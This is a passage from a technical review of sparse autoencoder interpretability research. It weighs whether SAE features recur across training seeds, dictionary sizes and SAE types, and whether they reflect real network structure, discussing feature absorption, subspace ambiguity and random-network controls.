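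To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the atoms of another SAE, in this case the 49,152 atoms of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used four of them on average to reconstruct each original atom. It broke down an atom that fired on Albert Einstein into atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

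In one test, GPT-4o-mini had to pick an atom from five candidates using descriptions of the atom's parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 atoms. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with the most similar atoms from an ordinary SAE of about that size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

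This is good evidence that smaller dictionaries can partly describe the atoms of larger ones, but weaker evidence that those atoms are not units for the network. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and the remaining variance may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Features with related meanings also tend to have similar directions, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to their similar effects on the model's predictions. A meta-SAE could find common parts in such directions even if each one functioned as a unit in the network.

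### Choosing a dictionary for its use

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They trained classifiers to predict a property of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, from a single atom. The best size varied by data set. In a second test, they removed up to 50 atoms related to one concept and checked whether this damaged that concept without affecting others. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this test, though not consistently. These results support choosing by task, but provide no rule for predicting the best size in advance.

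Paulo and Belrose likewise call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They compare finding features to dividing a space into categories, which can be divided further. Neither group claims that unshared features are meaningless or that networks have no true units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggest looking for them with other methods. They also note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

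The view requires the competing descriptions to be about equally good, which low agreement between runs cannot establish. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations and reports an average matched cosine of about 0.35 between SAE seeds, which it interprets as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions". A cosine that low could also mean that some or all of the runs found poor solutions, so the claim needs separate evidence that the dictionaries reconstruct and explain the network equally well.

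Braun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to preserve a network's output instead of its activations. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the network and penalised any change in the predicted probabilities. Two SAEs trained this way with different seeds learned quite different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same output. But when the training also required the activations in later layers to match, the features became similar across seeds. The number of acceptable descriptions therefore depends on how much of the network's computation a description has to preserve.

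### Does the strict matching rule exaggerate the problem?

A defender of recoverable features can reply that Paulo and Belrose's matching rule is unusually strict. The rule sharply lowered the count of shared features in Jedryszek and Crook's handwritten-digit SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues, who compare only decoder directions, found that the average feature of a TopK SAE on GPT-2 reappeared in about 75% of other runs. But their network, layer and dictionary size differed from Paulo and Belrose's, so the whole gap between 42% and 75% cannot be attributed to the rule.

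Many features still go unmatched under looser rules. Paulo and Belrose obtained essentially the same share with nearest-neighbour matching. EleutherAI also dropped the cosine threshold and counted a feature as shared whenever the encoder and decoder matchings agreed. With 131,072 atoms on Pythia-160M, over 30% of features still failed this test. The reply is therefore right about the size of the number, but seed dependence is not an artefact of the rule.

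A better defence of SAEs is that the features that fail to reappear seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the network's predictions.

Another reply is that Song and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. That average is compatible with few shared features. If half of the matched pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. The figure is also a best case, and on Pythia it comes from smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose used. Someone who wants to steer with one particular feature still has to check whether that feature reappears.

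### Are the runs sampling a longer list?

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture suggests a more ambitious reply. If the network has far more true features than any dictionary has atoms, each run may find a different sample of them. The features that the runs don't share could then all be true, and the dictionaries would only be incomplete.

Stitching supports the premise by showing that small dictionaries lack information that larger ones contain. The seed results also fit, but only if the list has a very long tail of features that runs seldom find. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 1,600 of 16,384 atoms reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. If every run drew such atoms from one fixed list, that list would need at least 1,600/0.05 = 32,000 of them, about twice the size of the whole dictionary. This is possible, and a long tail would also explain why larger dictionaries agree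 less, because they would include more of the rarely found features. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of atoms unique to one run best fits a curve that levels off above zero as runs are added, but nine runs are too few to rule out a slow decline towards zero.

The combined atoms are harder to reconcile with this reply. A list containing "blue", "square" and "blue square" might be complete, but its entries would not all be atomic, and a sparse code could describe the same input in more than one way. Unmatched atoms also don't have to be separate entries on a list. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms of different runs span much the same subspace, so the runs may be dividing the same region of activation space in different ways.

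## The case that subspaces are recoverable where single features are not

Two runs can learn entirely different atoms that span the same space. According to the third view of SAE features, many features fail to reappear because the runs learn the same subspace but use different axes to describe it.

Any two directions in a plane span the whole plane, as long as they do not lie on one line. Suppose one part of each activation is a point on a circle, with the points spread evenly around it. An SAE with non-negative codes needs at least three atoms to cover the circle. One run may place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Each atom's nearest neighbour in the other run is then 60 degrees away, a cosine of 0.5, so no atom has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same plane, rebuild each point exactly with at most two atoms, and have the same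 average loss.

If the points were concentrated in a few directions, sparsity would favor one run's solution over the other's. For example, a point at 0 degrees needs one atom with a coefficient of 1 in the first run, but two atoms, each with a coefficient of 1, in the second. The view therefore applies where the data have no strongly preferred axes, or where the SAE cannot use them.

### Groups that the data determine

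*Independent subspace analysis* formalizes this idea for linear mixtures. It keeps the ICA model $x = As$ but divides the sources into mutually independent groups, within which sources may depend on one another. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2020) also requires that no group contain a smaller independent component, since such a component would form its own group. The circle meets this requirement because its two coordinates satisfy $s_1^2 + s_2^2 = 1$ however we rotate the axes, so each always restricts the other.

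In *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, the remaining ambiguities are the order of the groups and an invertible linear map within each one. If we rescale the data so that all sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, only rotations and reflections remain within each group. This is the "mixing within blocks" from the earlier ladder. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) uses an auxiliary variable to prove a nonlinear counterpart, in which each learned group is an invertible function of exactly one true group.

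Like ordinary linear ICA, this model cannot have more sources than observed coordinates. Block sparsity relaxes this limit, as ordinary sparsity does for single atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that each activation is a sum of contributions from at most $s$ of a much larger number of low-dimensional subspaces. If the subspaces are known, a greedy algorithm finds the active ones exactly from noiseless data whenever $s$ satisfies the earlier coherence bound for single atoms, with $\mu$ now the largest cosine between unit vectors from two different subspaces.

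Dalili and Mahdavi's guarantee is narrower for unknown subspaces. It covers a single feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, and an SAE whose atoms come in groups, with one group active per input. Every optimal solution then uses a single group, which spans the feature's subspace. They do not extend the proof to activations that combine several features.

Even a perfect solution does not determine the axes within a group, because rotating the group's atoms and adjusting its coefficients to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note in *Structuring Sparsity* that the rotation also leaves a penalty unchanged if the penalty depends only on the length of the group's code.

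### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

The main evidence from a language model comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using one billion tokens for each. Every SAE had 16,384 atoms, with 64 active per input, and the runs differed only in their initial weights. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few features were close to that average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares may be off by several percentage points.

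Stable and unstable features differ in how often they fire and in what activates them. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, describe what activates each feature. Its descriptions of unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Its descriptions of stable features more often concern phrases and their function, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. After being given 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy, without being told what the labels meant.

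In the earlier removal test, taking out unstable features did much less damage than taking out a quarter as many stable ones. Restoring the reconstruction to its original length did not change this pattern, so the damage does not come merely from shrinking the activation. At the average frequencies, the larger set of unstable features fires about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable set, so rarity cannot explain its small effect.

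### Where the unstable atoms lie

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked how much of the activation space each group occupies. They placed a group's atoms in a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the atoms extend along a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_k$ as each singular value's share of the total, the *effective rank* is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

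It equals $r$ when the atoms extend equally along $r$ directions and not at all along the others.

In sets of the same size, unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 500, or 65% of the 768 dimensions, and stable atoms had an effective rank of about 620, or 81%. Atoms that reappeared in at most 1% of runs had an effective rank of about 450, or 59%. An effective rank below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a group avoids part of the space. Even 768 random directions have an effective rank of only about 80%, because chance makes their singular values uneven.

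To compare runs, they projected the unstable atoms of one run onto the $r$ leading directions of another run's unstable atoms and measured how much of the atoms' squared length remained. One run's leading directions closely approximated the other runs' unstable atoms, although the individual atoms had almost no matches.

They also trained a linear classifier to tell one run's unstable atoms from its other atoms, and it worked almost as well on a different run. Its F1 score, which balances missed atoms against false alarms, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable". Labelling every atom unstable would score about 0.2. The unstable atoms therefore lie in a region that contains few of the other atoms and is similar from run to run. This does not show that they share a subspace, because a linear classifier detects atoms that lean towards one side of the space, whereas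 a subspace extends equally in opposite directions.

### A synthetic test of the mechanism

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace by itself could make features unstable. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 true features, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of 8 features, each with a coefficient of 1. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, but the atoms for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

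Features that share a plane limit the dictionary's spark to 3, which is far too small for sparse coding theory to guarantee unique codes with 8 active atoms.

However, the 25% is lower than a free choice of axes would produce. Two random directions in a plane have a 25% chance of being within the matching threshold of each other. If each run scattered 20 atoms at random in the plane, an atom would have a match in another run more than 99% of the time. The learned atoms must therefore point partly out of the plane, or bunch together in a few directions that vary between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the subspaces of these atoms are clearly more similar across runs than expected by chance, which is a weaker claim than that every run recovers the plane.

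The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs used. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable atom was active, added that atom to the reconstruction error and clustered the results. The cluster centres matched the true features considerably better than the SAE's own atoms did. So these features were recoverable in principle, at least when every coefficient was fixed at 1. The procedure requires knowing how many features share the plane, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

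### How much depends on the SAE

If the activations alone caused the ambiguity, every type of SAE should suffer from it about equally. On layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms, the types differed widely:

| SAE type | Active atoms per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
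| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of $k$) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The last JumpReLU SAE explains as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active atoms, but has about a third as many unstable features. The number of unstable features therefore depends on the training objective as well as the activations. Among TopK SAEs, a larger $k$ improves reconstruction but also produces more unstable features, which suggests that each additional active atom gives the SAE another way to build the same activation.

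The proportion of unstable features also depends on the network, the layer and the dictionary size. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms, it fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10, and it was 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew to 65,536 atoms.

With longer training, the share of unstable features levels off near 8%, which we would expect if several sets of axes fit equally well, but also if training keeps stopping at different local optima. In the control with random weights, the large stable group disappeared over a wide range of matching thresholds, which shows that the group comes from what GPT-2 learned. The control doesn't show whether the unstable atoms of an untrained network would also share a subspace.

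Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often. After about two million more tokens of training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE initialized with the atoms that reappeared least often did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same training. During the extra training, some of the reproducible atoms moved to directions that reappear less often, so such directions seem to help reconstruction even though removing unstable features does little harm.

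The paper states three limitations. Which features count as stable or unstable depends on the matching threshold and the cut-offs. The synthetic model identifies a mechanism that can produce unstable features, but does not show that this mechanism produces all of them in real networks. The pooled dictionary avoids a trade-off between stability and reconstruction only by drawing on several trained SAEs, so a single run may not avoid it.

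### Concepts that need more than one direction

A subspace is a more useful unit than a single feature if networks represent concepts that do not fit on one line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days of the week formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the network's predictions smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday.

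An SAE can represent such a shape in different ways. In *capture*, the same few atoms span the subspace that contains it and fire on every point. In *shattering*, each atom covers its own piece of the shape. In *dilution*, many atoms overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when $k$ of the dictionary's atoms span the shape's $k$-dimensional subspace, reconstruction is good enough, and every pair of atoms has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$ (0.2 for $k = 3$). They assume an ideal method for computing codes and a dictionary that already contains the right atoms.

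The five types of SAE they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a shape took many more atoms than the shape had dimensions. Some of the atoms for calendar years responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains seed instability, because different runs can learn different bases or different tilings of the same shape. Their closest test compares SAEs of different types, not different seeds. Atom directions aligned only weakly between SAEs, but the codes aligned strongly on inputs from a single shape. As they point out, any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry, so the strong alignment partly follows from good reconstruction and is weaker support than it seems.

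A finely tiled shape would look stable under the usual test. With just four atoms spaced evenly around a circle, every direction is within 45 degrees of an atom, a cosine of at least 0.71. An SAE that used a single non-negative atom for each point and kept its error within 10% of the circle's radius would need 32 atoms, and each would have a neighbour within 6 degrees in any other run. Tilings can therefore explain missing matches only if they are very coarse or the shape has more dimensions. The concepts that Bhalla and colleagues studied, such as days and colours, also have little in common with the word fragments that dominate GPT-2's unstable features.

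There is better evidence that small subspaces carry meaning. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs with grouped atoms on DINOv3, a vision network, and found that even groups with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar model on GPT-2 and tested whether the features that detect a family of words, such as weekdays, also identify which word is present. One group of six atoms identified the right word 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six atoms from the best ordinary SAE. In Mistral-7B, removing the month group's subspace reduced the probability of a month name, where one was expected, from 86% to 41%, while removing a comparison group's subspace left it at about 85%.

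### Is the shared subspace small enough to mean anything?

The unstable atoms of GPT-2 have an effective rank of about 500, over a hundred times the typical dimension of a concept in DINOv3. Subspaces that large would overlap heavily between two runs by chance alone. A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, 65% of the squared length of any set of atoms, and any two such subspaces share at least 232 dimensions.

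Agreement on fewer directions would be more informative, since 50 random directions contain only 6.5% of the squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the overlap for different numbers of directions, but they describe no chance level for GPT-2. A fair comparison would also need to account for the activations varying much more in some directions than in others, which could give every run the same leading directions. The classifier is stronger evidence because it compares unstable atoms with other atoms from the same activations.

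These results are good evidence that the unstable atoms of different runs lie in a common 500-dimensional subspace. They don't show that the runs have recovered the same concepts, because nobody could name a subspace that large or use it as a feature. It could consist of many smaller subspaces, for instance 170 of three dimensions each, but measuring the span of all unstable atoms together cannot reveal this. One could test this directly by sorting the unstable atoms of one run into small groups, perhaps by which atoms fire on related inputs, and checking whether the span of each group reappears in other runs.

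Crowding also works differently in GPT-2 than in the synthetic model, where 20 features share two dimensions, or ten per dimension. GPT-2 has roughly 1,600 unstable atoms, about three per dimension of their effective rank. Its 8,500 stable atoms are more crowded, with at least eleven per dimension, and still reappear, so crowding among the learned atoms cannot explain why some of them are unstable. Crowding among the true features could still be the cause if the unstable region holds many more of them than any one run has atoms for. If each run drew its unstable atoms from one fixed list, the reappearance rates would imply a list of at least 32,000 features, or over sixty per dimension.

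## Does recurrence across seeds show that a feature is real?

The three views disagree about whether a feature that reappears every time someone retrains the SAE must exist in the network. Researchers who think features can be recovered take recurrence as a sign of success. Those who see a dictionary as one useful description among many can reply that a feature may recur because every run has the same biases. On the subspace view, a feature that fails to recur may still belong to a real subspace.

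Call a feature *faithful* if its direction, and the inputs on which it fires, match something the network represents. Otherwise it is an artefact of the method or the run. Recurrence and faithfulness can combine in four ways:

| | Recurs across seeds | Does not recur |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The 80 planted features in generic directions that Gerasimov and colleagues recovered with different seeds | Probably the court-citation feature that one of Paulo and Belrose's runs had and another lacked |
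| Artefact | The principal components of data built from the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not orthogonal | The spare atoms in an SAE with 160 atoms for 80 planted features |

A faithful feature may not recur because it is rare, the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, or it shares a subspace with other features. Artefacts recur when they come from something all the runs share, such as the loss, the data or the form of the encoder.

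The value of a seed test therefore depends on how often artefacts recur:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{recurs})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{recurs})} = \frac{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{artefact})}\times\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{artefact})}$$

Suppose 60% of faithful features recur. If artefacts are accidents of single runs and only 5% of them recur, recurrence multiplies by 12 the odds that a feature is faithful. If artefacts come from the loss and 60% of them recur too, recurrence leaves the odds unchanged.

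### An error that sparsity rewards

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes *feature absorption*, an SAE error caused by the loss. It affects features that form a hierarchy, in which a child feature, such as "is the word *short*", never occurs without its parent, "starts with S". The child's atom takes over part of the parent's direction, and the parent's atom stops firing whenever the child is present.

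They first produced the error with planted features. Their data contained four orthogonal features, each with a coefficient of 1 when present, and their SAE had four atoms and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 (present on 5% of inputs) occurred only with feature 0 (present on 25%). The atom for feature 0 kept the right direction but no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became a mixture of both features.

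The L1 penalty favors the mixed atom $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, as it did the earlier "blue square" atom, because one coefficient of 1.41 replaces two that add up to 2. Both the true dictionary and the absorbed one reconstruct the data perfectly, but the average L1 penalty over all inputs is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 for the true dictionary and 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27 for the absorbed one. The true dictionary therefore does not minimize the loss. Another seed may help a run find the minimum, but the dictionary there still contains the mixed atom.

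Even if we knew the true features, we would hardly detect this mistake by comparing decoder directions. To detect it, we would have to check when each atom fires. The atom for feature 0 has a cosine of 1 with the true direction, but it does not fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain the feature. The mixed atom has a cosine of 0.707 with feature 1, just above the usual threshold of 0.7.

Chanin and colleagues did this on the language model Gemma 2 2B, using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. One SAE from the Gemma Scope collection has a feature that seems to fire on words starting with S, but it does not fire on "short". The network can spell the word, and a linear classifier trained on the activations recognises its first letter, so the information is present in the activation. A second feature, which fires on variants of "short", carries it instead. Its atom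 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly.

Setting the "short" feature to zero damaged the network's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the feature's atom, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the network used the part of the atom that represents "starts with S".

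They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some of their own, trained with either an L1 penalty or TopK on two other language models. This type of error therefore recurs across networks, layers and SAE types, but that doesn't establish that "short" would go missing again under another seed. The Gemma Scope SAEs can't be used to test this, because they all started from the same seed. The loss makes absorption likely wherever there is a hierarchy, but different runs might still absorb different words.

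Absorption probably doesn't cause the disagreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases both absorption and the overlap between seeds. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they caution that the existing measure may not suit SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Similarly, allowing fewer active atoms per input increased the overlap in their experiments, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs. Some of the settings that make features more reproducible may therefore make absorption errors more common.

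### Good explanations from untrained networks

Researchers often judge a feature by whether a language model can describe it, which is much cheaper than training more SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such descriptions depend on anything the network has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

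- the ordinary trained network;
- the network as it was before training;
- the trained network with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the output matrix;
- as a control, the trained network with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

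For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description from example texts. It then used the description to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in a set of texts. The scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained network, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer networks.

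An untrained Pythia-6.9B had a feature that fired on the word "papers", for example, whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents, and the description correctly identified the word. Such features need no training, because a token with a fixed embedding enters the network as the same vector every time. If the embeddings are sparse sums $x = Dz$, then a random linear layer $W$ gives

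$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sparse sum with the same code and different atoms. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random nonlinear layers may preserve this structure, and may also make activations sparser by themselves. They leave open which effect explains their results.

The trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a feature. In trained networks that number rose in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks, features in later layers still fired on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average explanation scores fail to show that SAEs learn more from a trained network, not that SAEs learn nothing more. They tested only one family of models and used only one model to write the descriptions.

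A good description cannot replace a seed test. In Gerasimov and colleagues' control, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also earned good descriptions, although few of their features were stable. The "papers" feature correctly describes the activations of an untrained network, but it is not evidence of anything the network has learned. Anyone who claims that a feature is real should specify whether they mean that it describes the activations correctly or that it reflects something the network has learned.

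### Persistence across dictionary sizes

Another way to look for faithful features is to change the size of the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ true features. They prove that, if the data are varied enough, a smaller dictionary that describes all activations exactly must use at least $2K$ atoms on some input. The earlier uniqueness theorem compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

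Their *recovery principle* concerns SAEs that have too few atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ atoms approximately recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. The theorem requires that the SAE use the right number of active atoms, that training come close to the lowest possible loss, and that each feature sometimes occur without any given other feature. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more features qualify, so the common features of a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones.

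To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted an atom as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. Of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs, 72.6% persisted on the Gemini model and 69.4% on the Nemotron model. More common features were more likely to persist.

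These numbers are far higher than the theorem guarantees. If feature frequency falls as the inverse square of rank, $T(m)$ is proportional to $1/m$ and the theorem covers about $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. With $C = 1$, that is 64 of 4,096. The results are compatible with the theory, but the theory did not predict a figure near 70%.

For the Gemini model, they also retrained SAEs of three sizes with one other seed each:

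| Atoms | Active atoms per input | Matched under the other seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The match between seeds falls steeply at 32,768 atoms. This fits the theory, because a larger dictionary captures more of the rare features, but the number of active atoms also doubled at that size. The percentages include atoms that never fire, and large dictionaries may have more of them.

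The smallest dictionary gives the clearest evidence that recurrence and faithfulness can differ. Since 91.8% of its atoms recurred under the other seed but only 59.2% persisted, at least 32.6% recurred but lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary. Part of this gap may arise because persistence at this size requires eight matches and recurrence only one. Another reason, according to Peng and colleagues' theory, is that a small dictionary saves atoms by merging true features that tend to occur together into mixtures called *molecules*. One atom of the 4,096-atom SAE fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate atoms in the largest SAE. If merging lowers the loss, several seeds may well produce the same molecule.

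### Do larger dictionaries cure absorption?

Peng and colleagues expect molecules to break up, and lost parent features to return, once the dictionary is large enough. In their experiment on the first letters of words, one feature of the 512-atom SAE fired on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 atoms, the best feature for the letter A fired on only 24% of the "ab" words and 39% of the "as" words. At 131,072 atoms, the best feature for A fired on at least 93% of each group. The temporary loss did not occur when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active atoms as the largest one, so they suspect that overly strict sparsity was the main cause.

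Chanin and colleagues concluded, less hopefully, that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is not enough to prevent absorption. They found more absorption in wider SAEs. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different kinds of network and Peng and colleagues varied size and sparsity together in their main series.

The theories also make different assumptions about how strongly features fire. In Chanin and colleagues' planted data, parent and child always have the same strength, so the child's atom can include exactly the right amount of the parent's direction, and the parent's own atom isn't needed when both fire. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can also be stronger than the parent. A child's atom that included the parent's direction would then sometimes add too much of it, and an SAE with non-negative coefficients cannot subtract the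 excess. Their proof that parents and children are both recoverable depends on this assumption. One could check it in a real network by comparing how strongly linear classifiers for a parent and its child respond to the same inputs.

### Which tests catch which errors

Persistence across sizes does not prove that a feature is faithful either. Principal component analysis returns the same first 512 directions whether one asks for 512 or 3,072, so all 512 persist whether or not they are faithful. Few principal components persist when the training data changes. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different collections of texts and found that typically about 1% of principal components matched, and at most 15%, whereas 26% to 59% of SAE atoms did. Some of those collections overlapped, which may account for the highest figures.

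Each additional test removes one cause that all the seeds share:

| Added test | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another type of SAE | Features that depend on one sparsity rule | Absorption, which occurs with both L1 and TopK |
| Another dictionary size | Mixtures that save atoms in a small dictionary | Biases that are the same at every size |
| Other training data | Features that depend on a particular collection of texts | Biases of the loss |
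| A network with random weights | Structure that comes from the input or the architecture | Errors in describing what the network did learn |
| Ablation (removing the feature) | Features with little effect on the network | A wrong name for a feature that does have an effect |
| Planted features | Any departure from the truth | Ways in which real activations differ from the planted data |

Ablation is most informative when combined with known answers. Removing the "starts with S" feature would show that it matters for most words that start with S, but only the classifier showed which of those words the feature missed.

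### What would settle the question

The most direct experiment would plant parent and child features, train many SAEs with different seeds, and count how many atoms fall into each of the four cells of the first table. Song and colleagues showed on planted data that agreement between runs can track recovery of the ground truth. The same comparison should include hierarchies in which parent and child vary in strength, and should score both each atom's direction and the inputs on which it fires.

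The first-letter task allows a similar test on a real network, because the correct answer is known for every word. Researchers could train SAEs on one layer with several seeds and shuffled data, then list the words that each run's "starts with S" feature misses. Comparing the runs would expose the gaps if each run missed different words, but not if most runs missed the same word, such as "short", because those runs would agree on the error.

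The three views predict different results. If features are recoverable, the atoms that recur across seeds should also fire on the right words, at least once the dictionary's size and sparsity suit the network. If a dictionary is one useful description among many, atoms should recur across seeds for each choice of size and sparsity but change when either setting does. If only subspaces are recoverable, single atoms should differ between runs, but small groups of atoms should together identify the same words in every run.

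## Can training methods make features stable, and at what cost?

A dictionary is perfectly stable if it is never trained. For example, if researchers use the same 16,384 random directions for every SAE and train only the encoders, all the SAEs have the same atoms. Any comparison of their dictionaries then gives a score of 1, even though the atoms contain no information about the network.

A training method may therefore raise stability by removing an obstacle, such as a weak encoder or too little data, that kept runs from reaching a solution the data determine. That would support the view that single features are recoverable. Or the method may narrow the range of dictionaries that a run can reach, in which case other dictionaries would have served equally well and the researcher's choice merely hides them. To distinguish these explanations, we can vary whatever the method holds fixed and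 check whether the features remain stable, or test the method on data whose true features we know.

### More training data

Of these training methods, using more data restricts the choice of dictionary least. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted strict matches by Paulo and Belrose's rule, and also used a looser count of features that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings.

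| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction gets close to its maximum long before the features settle, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction would stop training too soon. After 5 million tokens, one ReLU SAE, which used about 1,400 atoms per input, preserved 99.3% of the language model's predictive performance, compared with 99.5% for the reference. (Zeroing the layer's activations would score 0%.)

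Agreement on a partner is weak evidence that two features match unless their cosine similarity is also high. In one agreed pair, with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the 5-million-token run fired on medical topics such as cancer, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

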